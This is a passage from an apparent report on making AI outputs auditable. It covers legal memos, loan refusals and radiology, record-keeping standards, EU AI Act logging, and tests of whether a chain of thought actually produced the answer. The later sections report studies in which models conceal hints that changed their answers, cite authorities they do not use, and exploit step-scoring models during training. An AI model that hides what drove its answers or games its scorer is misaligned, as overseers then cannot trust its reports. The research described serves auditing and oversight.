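2. List everything that has to be true for the conclusion to hold, including anything the memo takes for granted.
3. Replace each item with the likeliest way it could be wrong, keep the others fixed, and work out the conclusion again.
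4. If the conclusion changes, show that item in the memo, with the evidence for it.

The alternatives in the third step need to be realistic, because almost any step of the reasoning could change the conclusion if the lawyer imagines a strange enough mistake in it.

| Step | What the memo has | Likely mistake | Result if corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing rule | Six years, for an ordinary contract | The contract is a deed, which has a limit of twelve years | In time until 2032 |
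| Start date | Payment due on 4 March 2020 | 4 March was the invoice date, and the customer had 30 days to pay | Deadline moves to 3 April 2026, so in time |
| Suspension or restart | None | The debtor acknowledged the debt in a signed letter in 2021 | Deadline moves to 2027, so in time |
| Computed deadline | 4 March 2026 | The count is wrong by a day | Still out of time |
| Date of the claim | 20 March 2026 | The court received the claim form on 2 March but issued it on 20 March | In time, because the date of receipt counts |

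The claim was 16 days late, so a one-day error in the deadline doesn't change the result, though it would if the claimant had gone to court on 5 March. The memo should still show the deadline, because a reader needs it to see how narrow the margin is and because a larger counting error would change the result. This part of the memo can omit the invoice amount and the type of goods, since neither affects the time limit.

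The method needs an adjustment when a conclusion has two independent grounds. Suppose the memo also says the claim fails because the supplier never delivered the goods. Correcting either the time limit or the delivery point alone would leave the claim failing on the other ground. Neither ground would seem to affect the conclusion, although the client could win if both were wrong. The lawyer should therefore test each ground as a separate conclusion. The method tests only the memo's logic, not whether the model relied on these steps.

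### Which steps need the most evidence

Models are generally better at finding dates than at applying rules to them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study based on a Polish legal qualifying exam, found that GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting details such as dates and parties, while the models' legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate. Newer models may do better, but the lawyer should still expect more errors in how a model handles the governing rule than in how it reads the date on the invoice.

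A model can apply the wrong version of a law even when it can tell the versions apart. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases from around the time a new Civil Code replaced older laws. Every model scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the old law did. Yet in a separate quiz, they identified which version a provision came from with at least 88% accuracy.

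A reminder to consider when the events happened, and whether the new law applied to them retroactively, raised GPT-5.4's score on the old-law cases from 24% to 42% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 1% to 11%, each at its highest reasoning setting. The reminder is easy to add and worth including, but these scores are still too low for a lawyer to rely on. A memo should state which version of the law it applies and which event makes that version apply, so that the lawyer can check both.

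Suspensions and restarts are hard for a different reason, because the exceptions have exceptions. An acknowledgement restarts the six years only if it is in writing, signed, and made before the six years run out. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly on one simpler set of rules but only 90% on a set with three levels of exceptions. The evidence is fragile, since GPT-5.4 at first did poorly on 11 such questions but answered them all correctly when the researchers ran them again.

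The entry "none" is also the hardest to verify, because there is no document to open. The memo should state where the system looked, for example "no signed acknowledgement or part payment in the client's correspondence from March 2020 to March 2026". A lawyer who knows that the client kept some letters in another file can then see that the search did not cover them.

*Evaluating Transparent Reasoning in Large Language Models for Accountable Critical Tasks*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, offers a useful format for steps that do rest on a document. Physicians and law students broke real cases into observations, each with a reason and the decision it supported. In the memo, the observation is that the invoice required payment by 4 March 2020. The reason is that a claim for payment arises when the customer fails to pay on time, and the decision is that the six years started then. With all three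 set out, the lawyer can see whether the mistake is in the fact or in the law.

### Overload, secrecy and gaming

Showing steps can overload the reader, as both the FDA and the Court of Justice warned. But the memo needs only about five lines to cover the steps its conclusion depends on, and asking for particular steps can make an output shorter. When Raina and colleagues named the four legal steps in the prompt, GPT-5.4's answers were 28% shorter than when they left the structure to the model. The students also rated these answers as more thorough and more concise. Naming the steps helped the reader but did not make the predictions more accurate.

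Companies may also object that showing steps would reveal trade secrets. This objection is weak for the memo because its steps come from the client's file and the law. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's raw chain of thought, and the summary it can supply instead was empty in half the cases where Raina and colleagues named no steps. The students could still mark the legal reasoning because the model set it out in its answer.

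Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when the result depends on what is kept secret, as with the Houston teachers, who could not see the calculation behind their scores. The lender's 40% ceiling is a milder case. A single refusal letter reveals little, but a competitor who collected thousands of detailed letters could work out much of a scorecard. The lender can tell each applicant only about the limits that decided their own case and show the full scorecard to its supervisor.

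Applicants might use what they learn to game the system, but some of the changes they make to pass also make the loan safer. An applicant who learns of the 40% ceiling, for example, can pay off debts costing £150 a month. Hiding those debts is harder because the lender checks the credit file. The risk is greater when a factor is easy to fake, such as the stated purpose of a loan. A US lender must still name that factor if it was a principal reason for a refusal, but it need not explain which purposes score well.

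Developers often train a second model to score each step, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses without reasoning any better. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) avoids a scoring model by comparing each claim with a rule, a calculation or the output of a solver. An auditor can likewise favour steps that someone can check against outside evidence. For example, a short program can recompute the memo's deadline, and a lawyer can open the invoice, however persuasively the model explained either step.

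### Tasks without natural steps

Some tasks have no natural steps to write down. A radiologist may recognise a fracture at a glance, and a written account of how may add little. Asking a model for such an account can make its answer worse. When Yao and colleagues had four models describe the images before diagnosing, accuracy fell by 3 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of description. Radiologists' own summaries of the images raised GPT-5's accuracy by 42 points, so the models could use a good description but could not reliably write one.

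In such a case, the conclusion often depends mainly on the finding itself. An output that states "fracture of the left wrist" and marks the place on the X-ray lets a radiologist check the finding by looking, without a paragraph about lines and shadows. Trials of the system's results, like the one in mammography, are better evidence than such a paragraph that it recognises fractures reliably. Later steps, such as the choice of treatment, can still appear in words. If the system recommends surgery because the bone is out of place, the surgeon needs to see that reason and the measurement behind it.

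## Choosing a form of explanation and keeping the record

The unpaid-invoice memo's conclusion depends on about five steps. The firm could list them with a source for each, give the lawyer the model's chain of thought, or have a short program work out the deadline. Each form lets the lawyer check different things. Whichever it chooses, the firm also has to keep a record detailed enough for someone else to check the output years later.

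### Models that people can read directly

A scorecard needs no separate explanation, because anyone who has it can add up the points and see how the lender decided. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, summarise the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for such models. She argues that explanations added afterwards to an opaque model are inadequate and possibly harmful when the stakes are high, so developers should use readable models wherever they can.

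A readable model may be less accurate. In Pratama and Tseng's study, a logistic regression made more mistakes than a combination of five models. A readable model can also have unreadable inputs, such as a loan grade that doesn't show the missed payments behind it.

A scorecard cannot read a contract or write a memo, but a lender can divide the work between a language model and a fixed rule. The model could copy the income and debts from the applicant's documents, and the rule could compare them with the 40% ceiling. The reviewer then only has to check the copied figures against the documents and the rule against the lender's policy.

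### Chain of thought, and what companies withhold

A free chain of thought, which the model writes without a set format, can contain doubts and abandoned attempts that are left out of the answer. For the memo, it might include a question about whether the contract was a deed, which would have a longer time limit, and a lawyer would want to see that. But a chain of thought can be long and disorderly, and it takes experiments to find out whether its steps produced the answer.

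Customers of two leading AI companies can't get a model's raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, no setting returns it. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. The newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, omit the summary by default, so a firm that never changes the setting will have none on file. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, which the firm can return to Anthropic to continue a conversation but cannot read.

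OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its reasoning models, up to GPT-6.2 Astra. It provides a summary only on request and returns encrypted reasoning for use in later requests. Anthropic says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI limits the reuse of encrypted reasoning partly to guard against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, provide their raw chain of thought. A firm that must keep this text could use such a model if its answers are good enough.

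A summary is useful for finding errors but is poor evidence that there are none. Suppose that, according to the memo, the six-year limitation period did not restart, and the summary doesn't mention the debtor's 2021 letter. The auditor cannot tell from the summary whether the model never received the letter, the model read and dismissed it, or the summarising model left it out. A list of the documents the model received would at least show whether the letter was among them.

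If the summary did mention the letter and gave a reason for dismissing it, the auditor could check that reason against the law. A mistake in the summary would also be worth following up, though it might be the summarising model's mistake and not appear in the memo.

Anthropic warns that several of its newest models might refuse a request for their internal reasoning. A firm can instead ask the model for the rule, facts and sources that support its conclusion.

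### A conclusion followed by its justification

Lawyers already learn to write the conclusion first, then the rule, then how the rule applies to the facts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, tested whether the same structure helps language models. They gave four small models 1,618 yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. Their prompt told the model to commit to an answer, support it with specific facts, defend it in the terms of the field and repeat the conclusion.

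| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Answer without explaining | 80.9% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 78.6% |
| Answer, then give a structured justification | 83.9% |

The gain is less certain than it looks. On questions about hearsay, the structured prompt scored 54.5%, little better than a coin toss. When the researchers removed the instructions to state the answer clearly and set it apart, average accuracy fell to 51.0%. On the financial questions it fell to 35.1%, well below chance, although the same models had scored 94.3% when they simply answered. The scoring program may have failed to find the answers in less orderly text, in which case part of the benefit came from making answers easier to find.

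Qian and colleagues also scored the explanations automatically, giving credit for features such as an answer in the first or last 200 characters, technical terms, and phrases like "based on". Correct answers tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.42. But Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a justification can have all these features and still contain false facts. They also warn that the format may make wrong answers more convincing, and they did not have experts judge the justifications.

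The better argument for this format is that it makes the reader's job easier. If every memo has a line for suspensions and restarts, the lawyer knows where to look and will notice if the line is blank. The format does not show how the model reached its answer. When a model writes its conclusion first, it writes the reasons with the conclusion already on the page, so the firm should present those reasons as a defence of the answer to be checked against the evidence, not as an account of how the model worked.

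### Claims tied to sources

A source beside each claim lets the reader check the claim without trusting the model, provided the source supports it. *Auditable by Construction* tested whether a stricter way of finding evidence produces better citations. Its system uses an ontology, which is a fixed vocabulary of companies, reporting periods and financial concepts with defined links between them, and traces every passage it selects to a page, a filing and a company.

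On 145 questions about company reports, the ontology did not make the answers more accurate. The system with the ontology got 11.0% right, compared with 11.7% for ordinary keyword search and 4.1% for a model with no documents. These figures are low partly because the scoring required exact matches and the model was small.

The ontology did improve the citations, raising their average F1 score to 0.515, compared with 0.463 for keyword search. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of cited passages that were correct and R is the share of the correct passages that the answer cited. For example, an answer that cites four passages, including two of the three it needs, has P = 0.50, R = 0.67 and F1 = 0.57. Even with the ontology, a finance controller would have found many citations wrong or missing.

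The methods differed most clearly in how often they selected filings from the wrong company. Keyword search did so in 73 of 435 selections, and the ontology system in none of 426, because a rule excluded those filings. For a question about Amazon's 2019 net income, keyword search ranked a Nike filing first, just ahead of the right page of Amazon's report. Both methods still led to the correct figure, so an auditor who saw only the answers would not have known that one search had selected a filing from the wrong company.

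The ontology system had no such rule for dates. Its second and third choices for the Amazon question came from 2017, and for questions that named a year, about a fifth of its selections were from the wrong period. Its search record makes this fault easy to see and to trace to a design choice.

The study has not yet compared the system with a keyword search limited to the right company, which might do as well at much lower cost. It also did not test whether the search records help reviewers catch mistakes.

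### Argument graphs

A list of reasons for one conclusion can leave out the case against it. An argument graph shows both sides and links arguments to the ones they attack or support. Bowers and Ludäscher had a language model build one from 164 pages of written argument in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case. The question was whether a disability campaigner could sue a hotel over its booking website when she never intended to stay there.

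The graph has 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 supporting links. The most contested argument, that she had personally experienced discrimination, has five attacks against it. A lawyer can look up each attack in the briefs and decide whether it succeeds.

A tidy graph can still be wrong about the law, and a reader can't tell from the graph if the model missed an argument. Counting the arguments is also a poor way to judge how close a case is. The model classed the case as close because it found 21 arguments on one side and 19 on the other, but one binding precedent can outweigh a dozen weaker points.

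The model also wrote a program to check the graph. The program confirms that every link joins two listed arguments, then prints that the order of the briefs is consistent. It never compares the order of any two briefs, so it would print the same message for an impossible sequence. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to examine the program and decide whether to trust it.

A graph of 40 arguments would be too much for the memo. If the parties dispute whether the 2021 letter restarted the six-year period, the firm could set out the best argument on each side and the decision that settles the question.

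### Steps run as code or checked as proof

Bowers and Ludäscher also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is a prime number. It wrote a one-line program that tries every possible divisor up to the square root, and answered yes. Anyone can run the program, but they have to trust that it is correct. It gives the right answer here, but it would also wrongly classify 1 as prime.

The model then produced a certificate, which is easier to check than to find. For a number N, the certificate lists the prime factors of N − 1, here 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a number *a*. The checker confirms that *a*^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, and that *a*^((N−1)/p) leaves a different remainder for every prime factor p. If both are true, N is prime, no matter who or what produced the certificate. Finally, the model wrote a proof for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows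 from the rules of logic.

Few steps in law or medicine allow this kind of proof, but many contain calculations. A program can add six years to 4 March 2020 and get 4 March 2026 every time, but if the start date is wrong, the result will be wrong too. A formal proof has the same limit, because it takes its premises as given.

The most useful memo would combine several forms of explanation. It would begin with the conclusion, list the five steps, and link to the invoice and the claim form. A program would calculate the deadline, but the lawyer would still have to judge whether the six-year rule applies.

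### A record that a stranger can follow

Accountants already have a test for whether a record contains enough information. It appears in *AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 requires working papers to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The PCAOB drew on a US government audit standard in drafting the test.

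The experienced auditor knows the profession and has studied the company's industry, so the papers don't have to explain accounting. The memo's equivalent reader is a lawyer who knows the rules on time limits but has never met the client.

Several of the standard's rules would suit law firms and AI systems, although it does not apply to them. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant issue. An oral explanation alone cannot make up for missing evidence. Auditors have 14 days after releasing the report to complete the file. After that, they may add to it if they record the date, their name and the reason, but they may not delete anything. They must keep the file for seven years.

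The table applies this approach to the memo. In this version of the example, the reviewing lawyer finds the debtor's letter in a second file.

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact question and every document supplied | "Is this claim out of time?", with the contract, invoice and claim form |
| Model version | The full version name and the time of the request | The provider's version name; 1 April 2026, 10:14 |
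| Instructions | The standing instructions and the prompt, word for word | "Apply English law. List anything you looked for and did not find." |
| Retrieved documents | The search terms, the places searched and the passages returned | Searched the main correspondence folder for "acknowledge" and "part payment"; no results |
| Tool calls | Each request to another program, and its result | Date calculator: 4 March 2020 plus six years is 4 March 2026 |
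| Settings | Reasoning effort, length limit and any other options | High effort; the model finished its answer within the limit |
| Written steps | The steps in the answer, and any reasoning summary, labelled as a summary | Rule, start date, restart, deadline, date of claim |
| Answer | The model's original words | "The claim is 16 days out of time." |
| Reviewer | Name, date and what the reviewer checked | The supervising solicitor's name; 2 April 2026; opened the invoice and both correspondence files |
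| Changes made | The old and new text, with the reason | Found a signed letter of 14 June 2021; changed the conclusion to "in time until 14 June 2027" |

A lawyer who reads this record can see that the first answer was wrong because the search covered only one folder. If the firm had kept only the corrected memo, nobody reading the file would know that other memos might have the same fault.

Some fields are easy to record incorrectly. OpenAI lets customers change the reasoning effort during a conversation on some models, but its responses continue to report the original setting. A firm that copies the setting from the response could record "low" for an answer the model produced at "high". To avoid this, the firm needs to keep its own log of changes to the setting.

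The search history can have gaps too. The system in *Auditable by Construction* records why it rejected passages during its search, but not why it left out others at the final ranking. In a legal search, the 2021 letter could be among the passages left out at that last stage. A firm should therefore keep the passages that narrowly missed selection as well as those the model received.

### Why a second run may give another answer

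An auditor might want to check a stored answer by giving the same model the same inputs again. A language model may answer differently even if nothing has gone wrong. It writes text in small pieces, giving each candidate for the next piece a score, zᵢ. It then converts the scores into probabilities and picks one at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, it almost always picks the first. One different word early on, such as "deed" in place of "contract", can change the rest of the output.

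A temperature of zero removes this randomness, but customers can't always choose it. Anthropic's newest models allow only the default temperature. Even at zero, a hosted model's answers can vary because small rounding differences may depend on the hardware and the other requests the model is processing at the same time. The provider may also have withdrawn the model, or the firm may have added documents to its database.

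Repeating a run is easier when the model is on the firm's own computers. *Auditable by Construction* ran a local model three times at temperature zero with the same stored passages, and the answers matched exactly. The paper treats this as evidence of reproducibility but not of reliability, since a wrong answer would repeat just as exactly.

The firm should store exactly what the model received and wrote, so that an auditor can check the steps without repeating the run. Reruns can still give the lawyer reason to check the memo more closely, for example if the model answers in three out of ten that the claim is within the time limit, though the count does not show which answer is right.

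This may not be enough where someone has a right to verify the result independently, as the Houston teachers argued they did. An employer that scored staff with a hosted language model might not be able to reproduce its own scores. A fixed formula, or a model the employer runs itself and keeps unchanged, would be much easier to defend.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

EU law will require part of this record for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used for credit scoring, according to the European Parliament's summary of the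 amended dates.

The Act specifies individual log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A lender has no such list for credit scoring, so it must work out with its supplier which events to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each output and giving every dataset and training run an identifier, so engineers can trace a fault to its source.

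*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to comply when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who should check what. Courts may not read Article 12 so broadly, since its text requires the names of human verifiers only for biometric systems. The argument is still sound as a matter of good practice. In the memo's record, only the fields for the reviewer and the changes explain the final answer.

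The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets out the supplier's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the user's. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs with the records that law requires.

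Six months would often be too short. A refused applicant may take longer to discover that a debt on their file belongs to someone else, and a client may sue a law firm years after relying on its memo. The accountants' seven years would cover most such cases, but these records contain personal data, which data protection law does not let an organisation keep indefinitely just in case. A lender could set the period by how long an applicant has to complain or sue, and keep the record longer if a dispute is under way.

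## Testing whether the written steps produced the answer

A lawyer who relies on the unpaid-invoice memo doesn't need to know how the model reached its conclusion. If the six-year rule applies and the dates are right, the argument holds, even if the model reached the answer before writing the steps. As with the 46% in the loan refusal, the steps only have to form a valid argument that a reader can check.

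A charge of discrimination depends on the true cause of the decision. Suppose a lender's language model recommends refusing an applicant whose repayments are well under the 40% ceiling, on the grounds that she has been in her current job for only four months. That is true, and a lender may lawfully count it against her. But if the model would have recommended approval for the same file under a different surname, the stated reason omits the surname's effect on the decision. In the US, a denial notice must also give the factors the lender actually used, and a government agency cannot defend a decision in court with reasons it adds later.

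Barez and colleagues say a chain of thought is faithful only if each step affects the answer and the chain includes every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation. They treat soundness, meaning correct logic or law, as separate, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. A reader can judge soundness by reading the chain, but researchers can learn what caused the answer only by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes too.

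### Planting a hint

The most common test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the model admits using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
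3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. Read the model's reasoning and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, using hints, on two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

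*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models still acknowledged hints significantly more often than ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues report that, in that study, DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, 7%.

Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint made a large difference to the rate, but model size made little. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

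| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share acknowledging it |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data labelled this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

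The models' written steps least often disclosed the two hints that most resemble material found in professional work, which were an expert's opinion and the model's own earlier output. A referral letter may already contain the phrase "probably iron deficiency", and a law firm's file may well include a memo the model wrote earlier.

These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgements are counted. The figures in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4, an AI judge that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. Young's other method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. That method gave a rate of 97.3% for professor hints. The models apparently mentioned the professor in nearly every case, but the judge found an admission of reliance in only about half.

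A buyer can learn little from a single figure for how often a model acknowledges hints. DeepSeek-R1, for example, acknowledged them 39% of the time in Yanda Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed between studies, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

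An acknowledgement rate also leaves out how often hints change a model's answers. Hints changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's. Qwen acknowledged the hints far more often (68.3% against 39.7%), but it also followed more of them, so for both models roughly one hinted answer in seven was changed by a hint the model didn't acknowledge. A hospital choosing between the two would want to know both how often hints change each model's answers and how often the model acknowledges them.

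Young also compared the models' private reasoning with the answers they gave the user. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the questions required a single choice, and a short answer leaves little room to mention sources. Either way, auditors at a firm that stored only the answers would have lost most of the acknowledgements, and companies that withhold raw reasoning don't give customers the text that contained them.

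### Removing or corrupting a step

Another test changes the written reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model to answer from what remained. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the model's answer with the full reasoning differed from its answer with none less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, the two answers differed more than 60% of the time. The model probably needed the written steps for the algebra but not for the science questions.

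The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning, and in one problem this plainly affected the answer. In that problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% from the false figure, found that this was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

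The usual score for this kind of test removes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the original answer. For a chain C with T steps and an answer *a*, it is:

S = (1/T) Σᵢ |P(a | C) − P(a | C without step i)|

The higher the score, the more the answer depends on the written steps. A low score means the model would have given the same answer regardless of them. In a hypothetical test of the unpaid-invoice memo, the model still has the client's documents and the answer is "out of time".

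| Step removed | Probability of "out of time" | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.95 | |
| The limit is six years | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Payment was due on 4 March 2020 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| The claimant went to court on 20 March 2026 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 3, or about 0.16. Removing the six-year limit makes almost no difference, even though the conclusion depends on it: if the limit were twelve years, the claim would be in time. The model learned the rule in training and can supply it when the sentence is missing. The score therefore measures how much the model relies on the written text, and it can be low even for a step that the conclusion depends on.

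Changing "six" to "twelve" would test the rule more directly, but the result can still be ambiguous. If the model still answers "out of time", the step may not have affected the answer, or the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of silent correction in arithmetic, where a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16 and a few lines later uses 13 for it in a sum. They also warn that deleting a sentence can leave text unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change only because the input is unusual.

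Few firms can run the full test. It requires access to the model's reasoning, a way to edit it, and the probability of each answer. A firm that runs an open-weight model has all of these. With a hosted model, the firm could put an edited set of steps in the prompt and count how often each answer appears over 20 or 30 runs, but the model might treat those steps as somebody else's claims rather than its own reasoning.

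### When the step-removal score points the wrong way

Researchers need examples that someone has already classified to find out whether such scores detect unfaithful reasoning. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) then compared automatic tests with those labels.

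Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, the step-removal score identified the unfaithful one only 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among chains with correct answers, those the experts called faithful scored 0.23 on average, and those they called after-the-fact justifications scored 0.41.

Angdembay and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A model that can solve a problem can still solve it without one of the steps, so its answer hardly changes and its score is low. A model justifying an answer it could not have worked out depends on every sentence of the justification. If they are right, a sound memo could score low because the model that wrote it is competent.

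The tests were least useful on wrong answers, where an auditor most needs them. Of the chains the experts called unfaithful, 69% led to wrong answers. Among wrong answers, none of the four kinds of automatic score did detectably better than chance at distinguishing faithful from unfaithful reasoning, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest ability. An AI judge that simply read the reasoning did better, ranking 83% of pairs correctly when the answers were right and 68% when they were wrong.

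The labels deserve some caution because the experts could not see inside the models either. They looked for visible signs such as skipped steps, and Shen and colleagues classified more than half of the unfaithful chains as "spurious", meaning that the reasoning had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Under Barez and colleagues' conditions, some of these chains could be accurate reports of bad reasoning. Wrong answers tend to come with bad reasoning, which may partly explain why so many of the chains labelled unfaithful have wrong answers. That share also depends on the version of the data. In Shen and colleagues' own paper, it is 204 of 389, or 52%.

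Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without human labels. They took problems that two small models had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. The step-removal score was again wrong more often than right, identifying the hinted chain 39% of the time for one model and 25% for the other. This is better evidence for their explanation than for the score being useless, because the comparison chains came from problems the models could already solve.

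The experiment also exposed a weakness in hint tests, because a model can change its answer after a hint by chance. When the researchers gave the models the failed problems again without a hint, the models got 59% of them right. Young's design reduces this risk because the model had to switch to one particular wrong answer and ran at temperature zero.

### Changing a fact that the explanation relies on

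An auditor can also change the rule or finding cited as the basis for a memo's conclusion. If the conclusion depends on that rule or finding, it should change too.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the written steps produced the answer when seven open-weight models responded to legal questions. In one set of human rights cases, they kept the facts the same and asked first about Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life, and then about Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. For example, prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters without consent probably violate Article 8 but not Article 3. The researchers told the models to name the authority they were applying.

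Across all the tasks, the models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs, but their verdicts followed it much less consistently. On the human rights cases and a similar task with US Supreme Court opinions, changing the authority changed the verdict in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases, depending on the model and the task. For obligations in confidentiality agreements, the range was 43.3% to 50.0%. When the researchers replaced the name of a cited US precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the models chose a different legal holding in at most 21.7% of cases.

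An unchanged verdict often has a legitimate explanation. A prison may have violated neither article, and the facts around a precedent may point to the right holding whatever the case is called. The best comparison uses the 12 of 30 contract cases per model in which the two obligations had different correct answers. A model that answered both correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models did so in only 50.0% to 66.7% of them. A model whose verdict stayed the same had got at least one answer wrong. It may have cited the clause without using it, or applied it incorrectly.

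The samples were small, and some of the changes were noise. On the first set of human rights cases, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, compared with 31.0% to 58.6% for changing the article. An auditor who tries this test also needs to measure the effect of rewording alone.

To test the unpaid-invoice memo, the firm could give the model the same file but with the contract signed as a deed. The limit would then be twelve years, so the conclusion should change to "in time". If it doesn't, the lawyer may not be able to tell whether the model ignored the rule or overlooked the deed, but either way has good reason not to rely on the model for this question.

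In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed a fact in the reasoning written by two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, which answer questions about scans and X-rays. If a model wrote that the heart looked enlarged and answered yes to "Is the heart enlarged?", the researchers would change the sentence to say that the heart looked normal, leave the image alone, and see whether the answer became no.

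The researchers gave the model each edit in two ways. One presented the edit as outside evidence, and the other put it where the model's own reasoning would normally be, so that the model continued from it.

| How the model received the edit | LLaVA-Med followed it | MedGemma followed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| As outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As its own reasoning so far | 73.5% | 61.6% |

An auditor using the first method would conclude that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its written reasoning, while an auditor using the second would conclude that the model mostly uses it. The second method is the better test of whether a model uses its own steps, but the auditor must be able to run the model directly. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so sensitivity to wording does not fully explain the effect.

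The models followed edits that swapped left and right much less often than the average suggests, which matters in surgery. When the edit changed whether a finding was present, and the model received it as its own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed it 86.0% of the time and MedGemma 74.3%. When the edit swapped left and right, the rates were 17.2% and 47.4%, though these come from only 29 and 38 cases. They suggest that "left" in the written reasoning is poor evidence that the model's answer concerns the left side.

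A model may also be right not to follow a false edit, because the image still shows the truth. When the researchers replaced the image with a grey square, both models followed the false text more often. Following the text can also reduce accuracy. MedGemma's fell from 71.8% to 47.6% when the edits were presented as outside evidence. If a model's answers depend on its written steps, a mistake in those steps will carry through to its conclusion.

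### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

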